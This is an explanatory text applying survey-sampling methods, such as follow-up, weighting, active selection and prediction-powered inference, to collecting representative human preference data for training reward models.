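Even when giving some people priority reduces bias, it may achieve nothing that weighting couldn't. Beaumont, Bocci and Haziza (2014), in *An Adaptive Data Collection Procedure for Call Prioritization*, argue that researchers can remove the same bias afterwards by using the same information about people to calculate weights. They would instead prioritize calls to reduce the variance of the weighted estimate.

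The earlier lending example illustrates their point. If each of its 200 reluctant annotators counts 2.5 times, so that together they match the 500 keen ones, the estimate rises from 48.6% to the correct 55%. However, the uneven weights make this estimate only as precise as one from 571 equally weighted answers. If the developer had instead pursued reluctant people until it had 350 of each kind, the estimate would also be 55%, but with the full precision of 700 answers. Pursuing them would therefore improve precision but remove no more bias than the weights do.

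Tourangeau summarises a simulation in which Beaumont and colleagues tested four ways of distributing calls. The simulation had three groups of people, a fixed budget and a limit of 25 calls per person. A call that produced an interview cost 25 times as much as one that didn't.

All four strategies gave unbiased estimates when everyone in a group was equally likely to respond, and biased estimates when the chance of responding was strongly correlated with people's answers (0.67). If the researchers knew each person's chance of responding, the total error was lowest when they cut back calls to groups close to their target response rate, and highest when they pursued the people most likely to respond to raise the overall rate. Neither the response rate nor the R-indicator was a good guide to the error. In real surveys, researchers have to estimate each person's chance of responding, so the best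 strategy would probably have a smaller advantage.

Other simulations suggest that it may help to balance the respondents during data collection and also weight the results afterward. Särndal and Lundquist used data from two Swedish surveys. According to Tourangeau, weighting removed some of the bias, but more of it disappeared when the respondents were also better balanced to begin with. Perhaps the people who respond only after extra effort to reach them differ from earlier respondents in ways the records don't capture.

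A developer who knows which annotators are wary of AI can weight their answers, and can pursue more of them if the weights become very uneven. Without a record of wariness, the developer can't rely on either method, but random follow-up still helps to the extent that people answer.

### Why field staff ignored instructions

Some of the weak results came from interviewers who didn't do what the researchers asked. Tourangeau and colleagues tested this directly in 2017 with 53 interviewers on a US tobacco survey. They scored each case by its expected value for money:

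$$B = \frac{\text{chance of responding} \times \text{survey weight} \times \text{value}}{\text{cost}}$$

They ignored the weights, which were nearly equal, and counted an interview with a teenager as twice as valuable as one with an adult. On randomly chosen days, interviewers received a list of cases and a driving route. The cases they worked on overlapped with the recommended ones by 62% on those days and by 52% on days without instructions. The instructions had no significant effect on miles driven, hours worked or interviews completed.

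The interviewers later explained that they aimed to complete interviews and treated them all as equally valuable, so it made no sense to them to drive past a nearby household that the system had left out. They would have liked to see the scores. They also had information that the software lacked, and some saw detailed routes as a slight on their experience. All of them said they valued planning their own day.

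A labelling company has similar reasons to ignore a developer's priorities. If the developer pays the same for every comparison, the company does best by filling each batch with whoever accepts fastest. Its recruiters know which workers are reliable, and a request to find people who distrust AI may look to them like a request for worse workers. The developer should explain how much the missing group is worth and ask the recruiters why those people decline. Under the scoring formula, if a reluctant person has a 4% chance of accepting and a keen person 10%, at the same cost and weight, the reluctant person has to be worth 2.5 times as much to get equal priority.

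Paying more for priority annotators would bring the company's interests closer to the developer's. Interviewers in an earlier telephone study completed more screening interviews when they earned a bonus for each one, but the doubled bonus in the 2010 experiment barely changed response rates. Bonuses can attract false claims, as with the Pew respondents who had probably lied about being Hispanic. The developer should therefore classify people by answers they gave before they or the company knew which group would earn more.

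It is safer to build the priorities into the software that sends invitations. In one experiment, a telephone survey's system moved each household to the top of the calling list at the time someone was most likely to answer. The share of calls that reached somebody rose from 9.9% to 12.0%, although it fell among people who had already refused once. When NSFG interviewers instead received recommendations about when to try each household, they reached 23.6% of households in the suggested period, compared with 23.0% without a recommendation. A developer that controls the queue of invitations can expect its rules to take effect, but should still test them on people who have already refused.

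### Annotator pools with no list of invitees

Random follow-up doesn't work with an open call for annotators, because the developer has no record of the people who saw the job and didn't take it. Labelling companies usually recruit someone else instead. Houseman criticised the same practice in surveys in the early 1950s, pointing out in *Statistical Treatment of the Nonresponse Problem* that substitutes tend to resemble the respondents more than the people they replace.

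Some developers have a partial list of people they could pursue. A labelling company knows which of its registered workers it invited, and following up those who declined would help its data represent all its registered workers, though not the public. A company with a chatbot has a list of accounts, which works if the target population is its users. Every developer can follow up a random sample of annotators who dropped out.

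To represent the adults of a country, the developer first has to build a recruited panel:

1. Draw addresses at random from a list that covers nearly every home, and choose one adult at random at each address.
2. Record each person's chance of selection. Someone who lives with one other adult has half the chance of someone who lives alone, and so counts twice.
3. Send each person an invitation with its own code, log the outcome and set a closing date.
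4. Draw a random sample of the people who haven't joined, and pursue them by another route, such as a visit and a higher payment.
5. Keep contact details and permission to use them, so that the same method works for members who skip a round.

Low participation changes the best allocation. Suppose a letter costs $2, 7% of people join, and each annotator who joins readily costs $136, as in the earlier budget. If each annotator recruited through follow-up costs $300 in all, $k$ is 1.35, and the developer should pursue 74% of the people who don't join. If 30% of those pursued agree, $100,000 is enough to send 1,360 letters and recruit 95 annotators immediately and 281 more through follow-up. Without follow-up, the same money would recruit 608 annotators, all from the 7% who join readily. Follow-up raises the weighted participation rate to 35%, so nearly two-thirds of the population would still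 be represented only by people who resemble them.

If 376 panel members made 28 comparisons each, they would produce about 10,500 comparisons, too few for most reward models. The developer could use the panel mainly to judge anchor items and show how far the cheaper annotators' preferences differ from the population's, and get most of the training data from the cheaper annotators.

The follow-up also takes time. It lasted a month in the NSFG and about ten weeks in the General Social Survey, and by then a developer may have retrained its model. The developer should therefore save the comparisons from the first phase and show the same ones to the people it pursues.

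## Deciding which comparisons to buy

A developer with the right annotators still has to decide what to show them. A model can write far more pairs of responses than people can judge, so a preference dataset is a sample of comparisons as well as a sample of people. Machine learning researchers have methods for picking the comparisons that would teach a reward model the most. They can reduce the number of labels needed, but they can also bias the results, much as an unbalanced pool of annotators does.

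### How machine learning picks items to label

In their course, Eckman and colleagues describe several ways to choose which items to label. Random sampling gives every item the same chance. Uncertainty sampling picks the items whose labels the model is least sure of, and diversity sampling picks items of different kinds. In active learning, developers label a batch, retrain the model and use it to choose the next batch.

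RLHF adds another reason to be selective, which researchers call exploration. A response that nobody has judged might be better than any of the familiar ones. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) argues that a fixed dataset could lead to the best model only if it covered practically every possible response, which is not feasible. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), the original RLHF method already explored by asking people about the comparisons on which several reward models disagreed most.

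The most informative items are often atypical, which machine learning researchers don't usually mind. Eckman and colleagues point out that survey researchers and machine learning researchers mean different things by "representative". Survey researchers want each group to appear as often as it does in the population, because they are estimating a population figure. Machine learning researchers often prefer equal numbers of common and rare examples, because they want to learn a rule that also works in rare cases.

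Liu, Shi and Sun give a formula for how informative a comparison is. Suppose two responses differ by $x$ on a single feature, such as length, and the reward model predicts that an annotator will choose the first with probability $p$. The comparison then contributes

$$\text{information} = p(1-p)\,x^2$$

At $p$ = 50% the first factor is 0.25, and at 95% it is 0.0475, so a toss-up is about five times as informative as a near-certain comparison. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes a selection method based on favoring near-ties.

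A predicted near-tie may occur because the reward model was trained on too few similar comparisons, in which case another label helps. It may also occur because people are divided. The prediction then stays near 50% however many labels the developer buys, and a rule that simply picks the comparisons predicted to be closest keeps choosing the same kind.

### A current method, step by step

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, describe a method from Google DeepMind that tries to measure only what the reward model doesn't know yet:

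1. The main model writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. The reward model has 100 small extra networks, each with different random starting values. For every possible pair of responses, each network predicts the probability that an annotator will choose the first. Sixteen responses make 120 pairs.
3. The algorithm calculates how much the 100 predictions vary for each pair. If all the networks predict 50%, the variance is zero. If half predict 20% and half predict 80%, the average is still 50% but the variance is 0.09, and an answer would show which half is closer.
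4. For each prompt, an annotator judges the pair with the highest variance.
5. The algorithm uses the 64 answers to update the reward model and the extra networks, updates the main model, and moves on to the next 64 prompts.

One prompt in the paper asks whether a comment is positive or negative. The method pairs the response "positive" with "neutral" because a choice between two wordings of "positive" would reveal little.

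This method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000 choices while using fewer than 20,000. Asghari and colleagues extrapolated that a million choices with the new method would match a billion with the ordinary one. Selection accounts for only part of the tenfold reduction, because the new method also updated the model after every batch, while the ordinary version collected all its choices from the initial model. They credit both changes with large gains.

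A larger reward model, trained on human feedback, simulated the choices in the experiment, so no people took part. The model gives each response a single score, so it can't represent two groups that want opposite things. The result is good evidence that the method learns one set of preferences quickly, but little evidence of how it would work with a divided population. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which presents another active method, warns that crowdsourced labels may contain several patterns of preference that such algorithms struggle to capture.

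Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared selection rules directly. For each prompt, 30 models wrote responses, a rule picked two of them, and a language model judged the pair. The researchers used the resulting datasets to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a main model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1:

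| Rule | Pair it picks | Main model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain outcome | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that each might be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Training on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by DeltaUCB or a similar rule produced a better main model than training on 60,000 chosen at random. The savings were smaller for the reward model, which needed about 40,000 comparisons. Choosing the most uncertain pairs produced a worse main model than random selection did, and the reward model was not significantly better. Melikidze and colleagues think that a clear difference in quality gives a cleaner training signal than a choice between two strong responses.

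Active selection gave little or no improvement over random pairs in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), although each cycle took about 20 times as long. The method chose prompts on which the model was uncertain and then pairs with a large predicted difference in reward. Oh, Lee and colleagues suggest that responses from a capable current model are already informative enough. This could explain the conflict with the results of Melikidze and colleagues, whose 30 models varied much more in quality. Oh, Lee and colleagues tested only one active method, on models with up to 7 billion parameters, and their labels also came from AI systems. A slower cycle matters less when people supply the labels, because then annotation is the main cost.

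None of these experiments measured whether the trained model moved closer to a population's preferences.

### How selection distorts the preferences

Suppose that 10% of users' prompts are contested, meaning that people with different values prefer different replies. Suppose also that annotators choose the more cautious of two replies 60% of the time on contested prompts and 45% of the time on the rest, and that a rule that selects near-ties assigns half the labels to contested prompts.

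In actual use, people prefer the cautious reply 46.5% of the time (0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 45). In the labels, they prefer it 52.5% of the time (0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 45). The developer would wrongly conclude that people usually prefer caution, even if the annotators represent the population perfectly.

A reward model doesn't have to learn this overall figure, because it can treat different prompts differently. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what happens when it can't do so fully. They proved that fitting the Bradley–Terry formula amounts to minimising

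$$\text{constant} + \text{average over collected comparisons of } D(p_{\text{true}},\, p_{\text{model}})$$

where $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, measures how far the predicted probability is from the true one. A model flexible enough to match every true probability makes this average as small as possible whichever comparisons the developer collected, provided it collected some of each kind. A less flexible model has to make errors somewhere, and it makes them mostly where the developer bought few labels.

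In the example, a fully flexible reward model learns a difference of +0.41 in favour of the cautious reply on contested prompts and −0.20 elsewhere. A model that can learn only one preference about caution for all prompts learns +0.10 from the selected labels, whereas the correct figure for actual use is −0.14. It would push the main model towards caution on the 90% of prompts where people tend not to want it. Real reward models presumably fall between these two cases. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* makes the broader point that pooled comparisons don't yield a neutral "human preference", because the score depends partly on how the developer sampled.

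Selecting pairs of responses with large gaps in quality may exclude most contested prompts, leaving the reward model with few examples of the disagreements that matter most for representing a population.

### Recording each comparison's chance of selection

Developers can correct this distortion by recording each comparison's chance of selection and weighting by its inverse, as survey researchers do with people. If $\pi_i$ is the probability that the developer buys comparison $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the annotator prefers the cautious reply and 0 otherwise, the weighted share is

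$$\frac{\sum_i y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i 1/\pi_i}$$

Suppose the developer has a random log of 100,000 user prompts, of which 10,000 are contested, and buys 5,000 comparisons of each kind. A contested prompt has a 1 in 2 chance of selection, so its weight is 2. An ordinary prompt has a 1 in 18 chance, so its weight is 18. The weighted share is (5,000 × 2 × 0.60 + 5,000 × 18 × 0.45)/100,000, which is the correct 46.5%.

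Because the weights are uneven, the 10,000 labels estimate the overall share only as precisely as about 6,100 randomly sampled labels would. But the developer has 5,000 labels on contested prompts instead of about 1,000.

Weighting works only if every comparison has some chance of selection. Most active methods always take the highest-scoring pair, so every other pair has a selection probability of zero. In *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) suggested either turning the scores into probabilities, so that high-scoring items are more likely, but not certain, to be chosen, or picking some items completely at random.

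Using scores to set each prompt's probability of selection usually gives less extreme weights than always taking the highest-scoring prompts. Suppose a developer takes the 8,000 highest-scoring prompts out of 100,000 and draws another 2,000 at random from the remaining 92,000. The high-scoring prompts each get a weight of 1, and the random ones each get a weight of 46. The 10,000 labels then give about as precise an estimate of the overall share as 2,400 random labels would, so the 8,000 high-scoring prompts add very little to that estimate.

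A method like Google DeepMind's selects both the prompt and the pair of responses, so the probability of buying a comparison is the chance of picking the prompt multiplied by the chance of then picking that pair. In the random portion, both should be picked at random. The probability may depend on earlier answers, but not on the answer to the comparison itself. If annotators can skip prompts that make them uncomfortable, the actual probability for contested prompts will be lower than the recorded one, so the developer should log skips too.

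Simple inverse weights are correct when a developer fixes the probabilities and draws a whole batch at once. If the developer picks items one at a time and recalculates the probabilities after each, the pool shrinks as it goes. For the $m$-th of $M$ picks from a pool of $N$, Farquhar and colleagues derived the weight

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right)$$

where $q_m$ is the chance of picking that item at that moment. If each pick in the example is equally likely to be contested or ordinary, the weight for a contested prompt starts at 0.28 and ends at about 0.11, with an average of 0.2. Ordinary prompts average 1.8, which gives the same ratio of one to nine as before.

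These weights make estimates more accurate, but they don't always improve a trained model. Farquhar and colleagues found that correcting the bias helped simple models but could be useless or harmful when training neural networks. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) explains that the bias from active selection can partly cancel out the bias from overfitting. Active selection favours difficult items, which makes a model's average error look too large, while overfitting makes it look too small.

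That work predates current reward models. A developer should therefore always weight the shares it reports, but train the reward model both with and without weights and test both versions on randomly chosen comparisons held out of training. The weighted data will still be more detailed in some areas than a random sample, as *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) notes, because weights can't supply examples that nobody collected.

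### Using AI labels as a cheap first phase

AI systems can also judge comparisons, at much lower cost than people. A developer can treat their labels as the first phase of a two-phase sample and collect human labels for a random part of it. Statisticians call one version of this method prediction-powered inference. If an AI system labels $N$ comparisons and people label a random $n$ of them, the estimate is

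$$\text{estimate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j)$$

where $f$ is the AI label and $y$ the human one. The second term measures how far the AI labels are off and corrects for it, so the estimate is right on average even if the AI system is biased.

Suppose an AI system labels 100,000 comparisons and chooses the cautious reply in 54.5% of them. People label a random 1,000 of these and choose the cautious reply 470 times, while the AI system chose it 550 times in the same 1,000. The correction is therefore −8.0 points, which lowers the estimate from 54.5% to 46.5%.

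The extra precision from the AI labels depends on how often the AI system and the annotators agree. If they agree on 750 of the 1,000 comparisons, the 100,000 AI labels add only as much precision as 10 more human labels would. If they agree on 700, the estimate using both is less precise than one using the human labels alone.

Giving the AI labels less weight solves this problem. The developer multiplies every $f$ by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, chosen to minimise the variance. In the example, the best $\lambda$ is 0.51, which gives an estimate of 46.7% that is as precise as one from about 1,350 human labels. At the earlier budget's price of roughly $4.86 per comparison, the extra 350 labels would cost about $1,700, so the AI labels are worth buying if all 100,000 cost less than that.

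Tests on surveys have found smaller gains. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, predicted 83 survey answers from people's demographic characteristics, using over 3 million US census records as the large first phase. Prediction models trained on survey answers made the estimated averages as precise as those from a survey with 7 to 12% more respondents. The best language models added less than 3%. Gains were larger for health than for opinions. Preferences between responses are probably more like opinions, but an AI judge can read both responses, which gives it more information than a respondent's age and income would.

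Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, used AI to simulate answers to one question about diet and two about public opinion. Averaged over the three questions, the uncorrected AI answers missed the true figures by 35 to 86%, depending on how the researchers generated them. Correcting them with 100 human answers and the best $\lambda$ reduced the average error to 3 to 5%. But the corrected estimates were on average only 1 to 7% more informative than the human answers alone, so most of the accuracy came from the people. With $\lambda$ fixed at 1, the corrected estimates were at least about a third less informative than the human answers alone. The researchers also found it better to use most of the human answers for the correction than for fine-tuning the AI system.

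### When the correction fails

The correction moves the estimate towards whatever the human annotators prefer. On the earlier comparison about lending money to a brother, 55% of the population prefer the cautious reply, but only 48.6% of the annotators do. If an AI system that simulates many people's answers estimated exactly 55%, the correction would be −6.4 points and the estimate would fall to 48.6%. Wei and Zhu warn that the method doesn't correct nonresponse or coverage bias in the human sample. More AI labels would only make the wrong figure look more precise. A developer should therefore take the human labels from the sample that best represents the population, such as a recruited panel, even if it is small.

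Errors can also cancel between groups. In that example, the two groups are the same size, and 40% of the keen people and 70% of the wary people prefer the cautious reply. An AI system that predicts 55% for everyone needs no correction overall, but it is 15 points too high for the keen group and 15 points too low for the wary group. The same can happen between subjects, for example if an AI judge overrates long answers to medical questions and underrates long answers to coding questions. The developer therefore needs enough human labels in each group and subject it cares about to calculate a separate correction for each.

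Correcting an average doesn't correct the individual labels that a reward model trains on. Wei and Zhu also apply the method to regression, using the human sample to correct each label's influence on the coefficients. A developer could similarly train on AI labels and add a correction to the loss for the comparisons that people also judged. In Wei and Zhu's tests, however, gains were usually smaller and less consistent for coefficients than for averages, and a reward model has far more coefficients than their regressions.

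The human labels also have to be ones the AI system wasn't fine-tuned on. Otherwise, its errors on them will look too small, and the correction will be too small. Each retraining of the main model changes its responses, so the developer needs a new random set of human labels in every round.

### More comparisons or more people per comparison

A developer with a fixed number of human labels can collect one answer to each of many comparisons or many answers to each of a few. Let $B$ be the total number of labels, $k$ the number of people per comparison, $\tau^2$ the variance of true support between comparisons, and $v$ the average variance between people judging the same one. If each label comes from a different person, the variance of the overall share is

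$$\frac{k\tau^2 + v}{B}$$

This is always smallest at $k$ = 1. Suppose support for the cautious reply varies between comparisons with a standard deviation of 20 points around an average of 50%, so that $\tau^2$ is 0.04 and $v$ is 0.21. With 3,000 labels, the choices are:

| People per comparison | Comparisons | Standard error of the overall share | Margin of error for an evenly split comparison |
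|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.9 points | Too wide to use |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1.0 points | Too wide to use |
| 10 | 300 | 1.4 points | 31 points |
| 100 | 30 | 3.7 points | 10 points |

The usual three labels per comparison cost little precision overall, and they can help to identify careless annotators.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) supports spreading labels over many items rather than concentrating them on a few. In simulations with a fixed budget, spreading did better in all 15 cases, significantly so in 14. Tests on three collections of conversations labelled for emotion showed diminishing returns. The second additional label on an item improved predictions of the other labels only about a third as much as the first. The paper limits these findings to its own datasets and procedures, and emotion labels may behave differently from preferences.

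Evaluation can require many labels on each of a few items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined how many labels a test needs to detect a difference reliably. With a budget of 1,000 labels, some measures that depend on the spread of opinion needed 40 to 100 people per item, which leaves 10 to 25 items. *Who and What?* (2026) suggests that the cost of so many annotators is probably why datasets rarely have annotators who reflect the whole population. It proposes concentrating annotations on the kinds of items where people's characteristics affect their answers.

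Some methods also choose which annotator sees which comparison. Liu, Shi and Sun describe several that estimate how closely each person's choices follow a shared reward and send more work to those who follow it best. A person with a consistent minority view would score badly, so the developer would lose the same people as with InstructGPT's agreement filter. Assigning comparisons to annotators at random is safer. If the developer needs extra answers from one group, it should record each person's chance of receiving each comparison, as it does for the comparisons themselves.

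In the earlier budget, 735 people make 28 comparisons each, including four anchor items. Five of the other 24 could use random prompts and random pairs of responses, and an active method could choose the remaining 19. The 3,675 random comparisons would estimate the overall preference for caution with a margin of error of about 1.8 points, after allowing for the similarity between one person's answers, which is precise enough to reveal a distortion like the one between 46.5% and 52.5%. Most comparisons would need only one answer, apart from the anchor items, which would have 735 each.

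## Combining the rounds into one training set

The last step of responsive design turns the data from several phases into one estimate. The equivalent in RLHF is to combine comparisons from several rounds and protocols into one training set for the reward model. The simplest way is to put every comparison in one file. The result is then an average over the protocols, in which each protocol counts in proportion to the amount of data it produced:

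$$\bar y = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\bar y_k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of answers collected under protocol $k$, $n$ is the total, and $\bar y_k$ is the average answer under that protocol. The formula does not account for how well each protocol represents the population. Because $n_k$ equals the money spent divided by the price per answer, the cheapest protocol tends to get the most weight.

The developer in the lending example stopped recruiting after 420 annotators, 120 of them wary of AI, and saved $42,840. Suppose it spends that money recruiting 243 people under the new protocol, at $176 each, and half of them are wary. Estimated support for the cautious reply is 48.6% under the old protocol alone, the correct 55% under the new one alone, and 51% with all 663 people combined. If the developer then recruits 735 people in a third round under the old protocol because it is cheaper, the estimate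 falls to 49.7% and the majority label is wrong again.

### Weights and their cost

Survey researchers correct the mix of people by weighting. In the simplest method, post-stratification, everyone in a group gets a weight equal to the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. The original pool of 500 keen and 200 reluctant annotators has these weights:

| Group | Share of population | Share of annotators | Weight | Prefer the cautious reply | Weighted count |
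|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 50% | 71.4% | 0.7 | 200 of 500 | 140 of 350 |
| Reluctant | 50% | 28.6% | 1.75 | 140 of 200 | 245 of 350 |

The weighted total is 385 out of 700, or 55%, which matches the population.

Uneven weights make an estimate less precise, because it relies more heavily on fewer people. The statistician Leslie Kish, whom *Health Surveys Using Mobile Phones in Developing Countries* cites on this point, worked out the cost. It is easiest to express as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted answers that would be as precise:

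$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For the 700 annotators, this gives the 571 mentioned earlier, a loss of about 18%. At $136 per annotator, the developer has in effect wasted $17,500.

The loss in effective sample size grows quickly when a group is badly under-represented. If a group makes up 10% of the population but only 7 of 700 annotators, each of the seven gets a weight of 10, and the effective sample size drops to 385. A reward model trained on the weighted data could easily learn the quirks of those seven people.

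Survey researchers often limit such weights, a practice called trimming. Capping the weight at 5 would raise the effective sample size to 591, but the group would then count for 5% of the data instead of 10%. When preferences are split nearly evenly, the cap lowers the total error as long as the group's preferences differ from everyone else's by less than about 32 points. In *Methodology of the Discrimination in the United States survey*, trimming changed nearly all the main results by less than 1% and none by more than 3%. Trimming is still a poor choice for a developer who cares about that group in particular, because the error it adds falls entirely on the group. Such a developer would do better to recruit more of the group's members.

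When data come from several stages, researchers multiply several weights together. *Sequential Surveying Within Existing Studies to Advance Research Expeditiously* describes a survey of people who had already answered a larger one. Each person's weight combined their group's known share, the inverse of the fraction sampled from that group, the inverse of their predicted chance of responding, and their weight from the first survey. A preference dataset might need one factor for people recruited through a random follow-up, one for group, and one for how the developer selected the comparison. The products can get large. With the earlier figures, an ordinary prompt judged by someone from the follow-up would count 2.66 × 18, or 48 times, while a contested prompt judged by an early volunteer would count twice.

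A developer also has to choose between weighting each protocol separately and weighting the pooled data once. For the 663 people above, the effective sample size is 586 with separate weights and 615 with a single set. The single set is more precise because the extra wary people from the new protocol make up for their shortage under the old one, but it assumes that wary people are alike whichever protocol recruited them. Comparing the separate estimates first is a useful check, although with about 120 wary people from each protocol, only a gap of around 11 points or more would be distinguishable from chance.

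### What weights can't correct

Weighting gave the correct 55% only because the 4% of reluctant people who joined had the same preferences as the 96% who didn't. If 80% of those who didn't join had preferred the cautious reply, instead of 70%, the population figure would have been 59.8%. Weighting would still have given 55%, removing 6.4 of the 11.2 points of bias.

Weighting could also make the estimate worse. If only 45% of the reluctant people who stayed away preferred the cautious reply, the population figure would be 43%. The unweighted estimate of 48.6% would then be 5.6 points too high, but the weighted one would be 12 points too high, because weighting gives extra influence to the reluctant people who took part, who differ from those who stayed away.

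*Computer-Assisted Mobile Phone Interviews in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* reviewed studies that compared weighted phone surveys with other sources, often face-to-face surveys. In five studies, weighting made the sample match the population even on demographic traits that the researchers hadn't used to calculate the weights. Results were mixed for the outcomes the surveys were meant to measure. A developer who checks weights only against more demographic figures could therefore be falsely reassured. The developer would learn more by comparing weighted answers to the anchor items with a recruited panel's answers.

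Weights can't help with people who have no chance of taking part. If nobody over 75 uses the annotation platform, the developer has no answers from that group to weight. Merging that group with people aged 60 to 75 lets the developer calculate a weight, but it assumes that the two groups want the same things.

### Training on weighted labels

A developer can use the weights in RLHF by multiplying each comparison's loss by the annotator's weight when training the reward model. A reluctant annotator's choice then counts 2.5 times as much as a keen annotator's. On the lending comparison, weighting moves the best-fitting difference in reward from −0.06 to +0.20, in favour of the cautious reply.

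A more flexible reward model can make up for an uneven choice of prompts but not for an uneven mix of annotators, because its input includes the prompt and the responses but not the annotator's profile. However large it is, it learns the average preference of whoever answered. To correct for the mix, the developer has to either weight the answers or add each annotator's group to the model's input.

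Eckman and colleagues tested a simple form of weighting in their experiment with offensive tweets. They call it population-aligned instance replication (PAIR), and it copies labels from under-represented annotators until the mix is right:

1. Divide each group's share of the population by its share of the annotators.
2. Multiply all the weights by the same constant, so that they come out close to whole numbers.
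3. Round each weight, and include each annotator's labels that many times.

They applied it to the set with six lenient and three strict annotators per tweet, drawn from an imagined population with equal numbers of each. The weights were 0.75 for lenient annotators and 1.5 for strict ones. They multiplied these by 4/3 to get 1 and 2, and so included each strict annotator's label twice. That gives 12 labels per tweet, but the copies add no information, and by Kish's formula the 12 labels are equivalent to only 8 independent ones.

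Unbalanced sets had worsened calibration, meaning that a model's predicted probabilities were further from the share of the original annotators who had called a tweet offensive. With PAIR, this gap stayed about as small as for models trained on the balanced set, however much lenient and strict people differed. Unbalanced sets had barely reduced accuracy, so PAIR could improve it only a little. Each result is an average over five training runs.

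PAIR didn't improve calibration for hate speech. When the researchers lowered lenient people's probabilities and raised strict people's by 10 to 20 points each, models trained on the balanced set had larger gaps than the others. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of hate speech, which made up 16.7% of the labels, and to the design of their simulation. The benchmark may also have contributed. If none of the original annotators called a tweet hateful, lenient people's probability stayed at zero, but a 20-point shift raised strict people's to 20%. The simulated population's rate was then 10%, while the benchmark stayed at zero, so a model that had correctly learned the population's view would score badly.

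This problem doesn't arise for tweets on which the original annotators were closely divided, because no annotator's probability reaches zero or one. On those tweets, where the mix of annotators is also likely to matter most, PAIR improved calibration for both offensive language and hate speech.

The experiment shows that weighting can carry through training to a model's predictions. It can't show whether the right weights are available, because the researchers knew each simulated annotator's group, and group alone determined how annotators differed. Real annotators sometimes misreport their characteristics, and a developer may not know which ones matter. The researchers also used yes-or-no labels and small classifiers, so nobody has yet shown the same for a reward model.

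Copying labels also makes fractional weights awkward to apply. In the lending example, the reluctant annotators need a weight 2.5 times that of the keen ones. Rounding this down to 2 gives an estimate of 53.3%, and rounding up to 3 gives 56.4%. Including every keen answer twice and every reluctant answer five times gives exactly 55%, but makes the training set nearly three times as large. Multiplying each answer's loss by its weight gives the same balance without the copies.

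### Balanced collection or later weighting

Survey researchers disagree about whether paying to recruit a balanced pool is necessary or whether weights can correct the mix of people afterwards. Beaumont and colleagues argued for weighting, as described earlier. Neusy and colleagues repeated the argument in 2022, and Tam and colleagues accepted it. But in Särndal and Lundquist's Swedish simulations, balancing helped even after weighting, a result Tourangeau considers important.

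Tam and colleagues state two assumptions behind the argument for weighting. Everyone must have some chance of responding, and within each weighting group, whether people respond must be unrelated to their answers. If both hold, a weighted estimate is right on average whether or not the sample is balanced, and balance affects only its precision.

The theory behind balancing turns out to rest on much the same assumption. Särndal, Lumiste and Traat (2016), in *Reducing the response imbalance*, compared a weighted estimate with the one researchers would have had if everyone had responded. They assumed that once the number of respondents in each group is fixed, any set of people in the group is equally likely to respond. The average difference between the two estimates is then zero, and its variance is approximately

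$$\frac{S_y^2}{m}\left(1 - p + CV^2\right)$$

where $m$ is the number of respondents, $p$ is the response rate, $S_y^2$ is the variance of the answers and $CV$ is the coefficient of variation of the groups' response rates. Perfect balance removes the last term. In their example, with 60% of people responding, it cuts the factor in brackets from 0.57 to 0.40. They describe this benefit as "modest rather than strong".

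The benefit is smaller still for annotator pools. With 7% participation and a $CV$ of 0.43, as in the lending example, balance would reduce the factor from 1.11 to 0.93, or by about a sixth. Part of the dispute is about terminology. Särndal and colleagues present their result as a lower risk of bias, since a survey estimate that happens to be far from the right answer is wrong whatever the reason, but their formula describes variance, which is the one thing Beaumont's side agrees that balancing reduces.

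Balancing helps more when the weights are crude. Researchers can't always weight on every combination of traits, because some combinations have few people or none, so they often match each trait's total separately. Särndal and colleagues tested this on a sample of 20 Estonian households whose incomes they knew. They went through the possible sets of 12 respondents and weighted each set on gender, employment and education separately. When response was fairly even, the average error for any given mix of respondents was at most about 15% of the true mean income. When response was uneven, the errors were much larger in both directions. We can't infer much about the size of the effect in real surveys from a sample of 20, but the test shows that a poor weighting model does less harm when the respondents are already more balanced.

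Särndal and Lundquist (2019) make a more precise argument in *An assessment of accuracy improvement by adaptive survey design*. They split the error left after weighting into a part that better balance can reduce to zero and a part that hardly responds to balance. The size of the first part relative to the second indicates how much a survey could gain from balancing. They, too, started from the observation that earlier gains had been modest.

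The best direct test is a 2021 experiment in the Detroit area. Zhang and Wagner designed it to measure what adaptive design adds once researchers have weighted the data (*The Additional Effects of Adaptive Survey Design Beyond Post-Survey Adjustment*, 2024). They looked at response rates, the mix of respondents, bias and variance, regression results and costs. The main benefit was smaller variance, as Beaumont and colleagues would have predicted.

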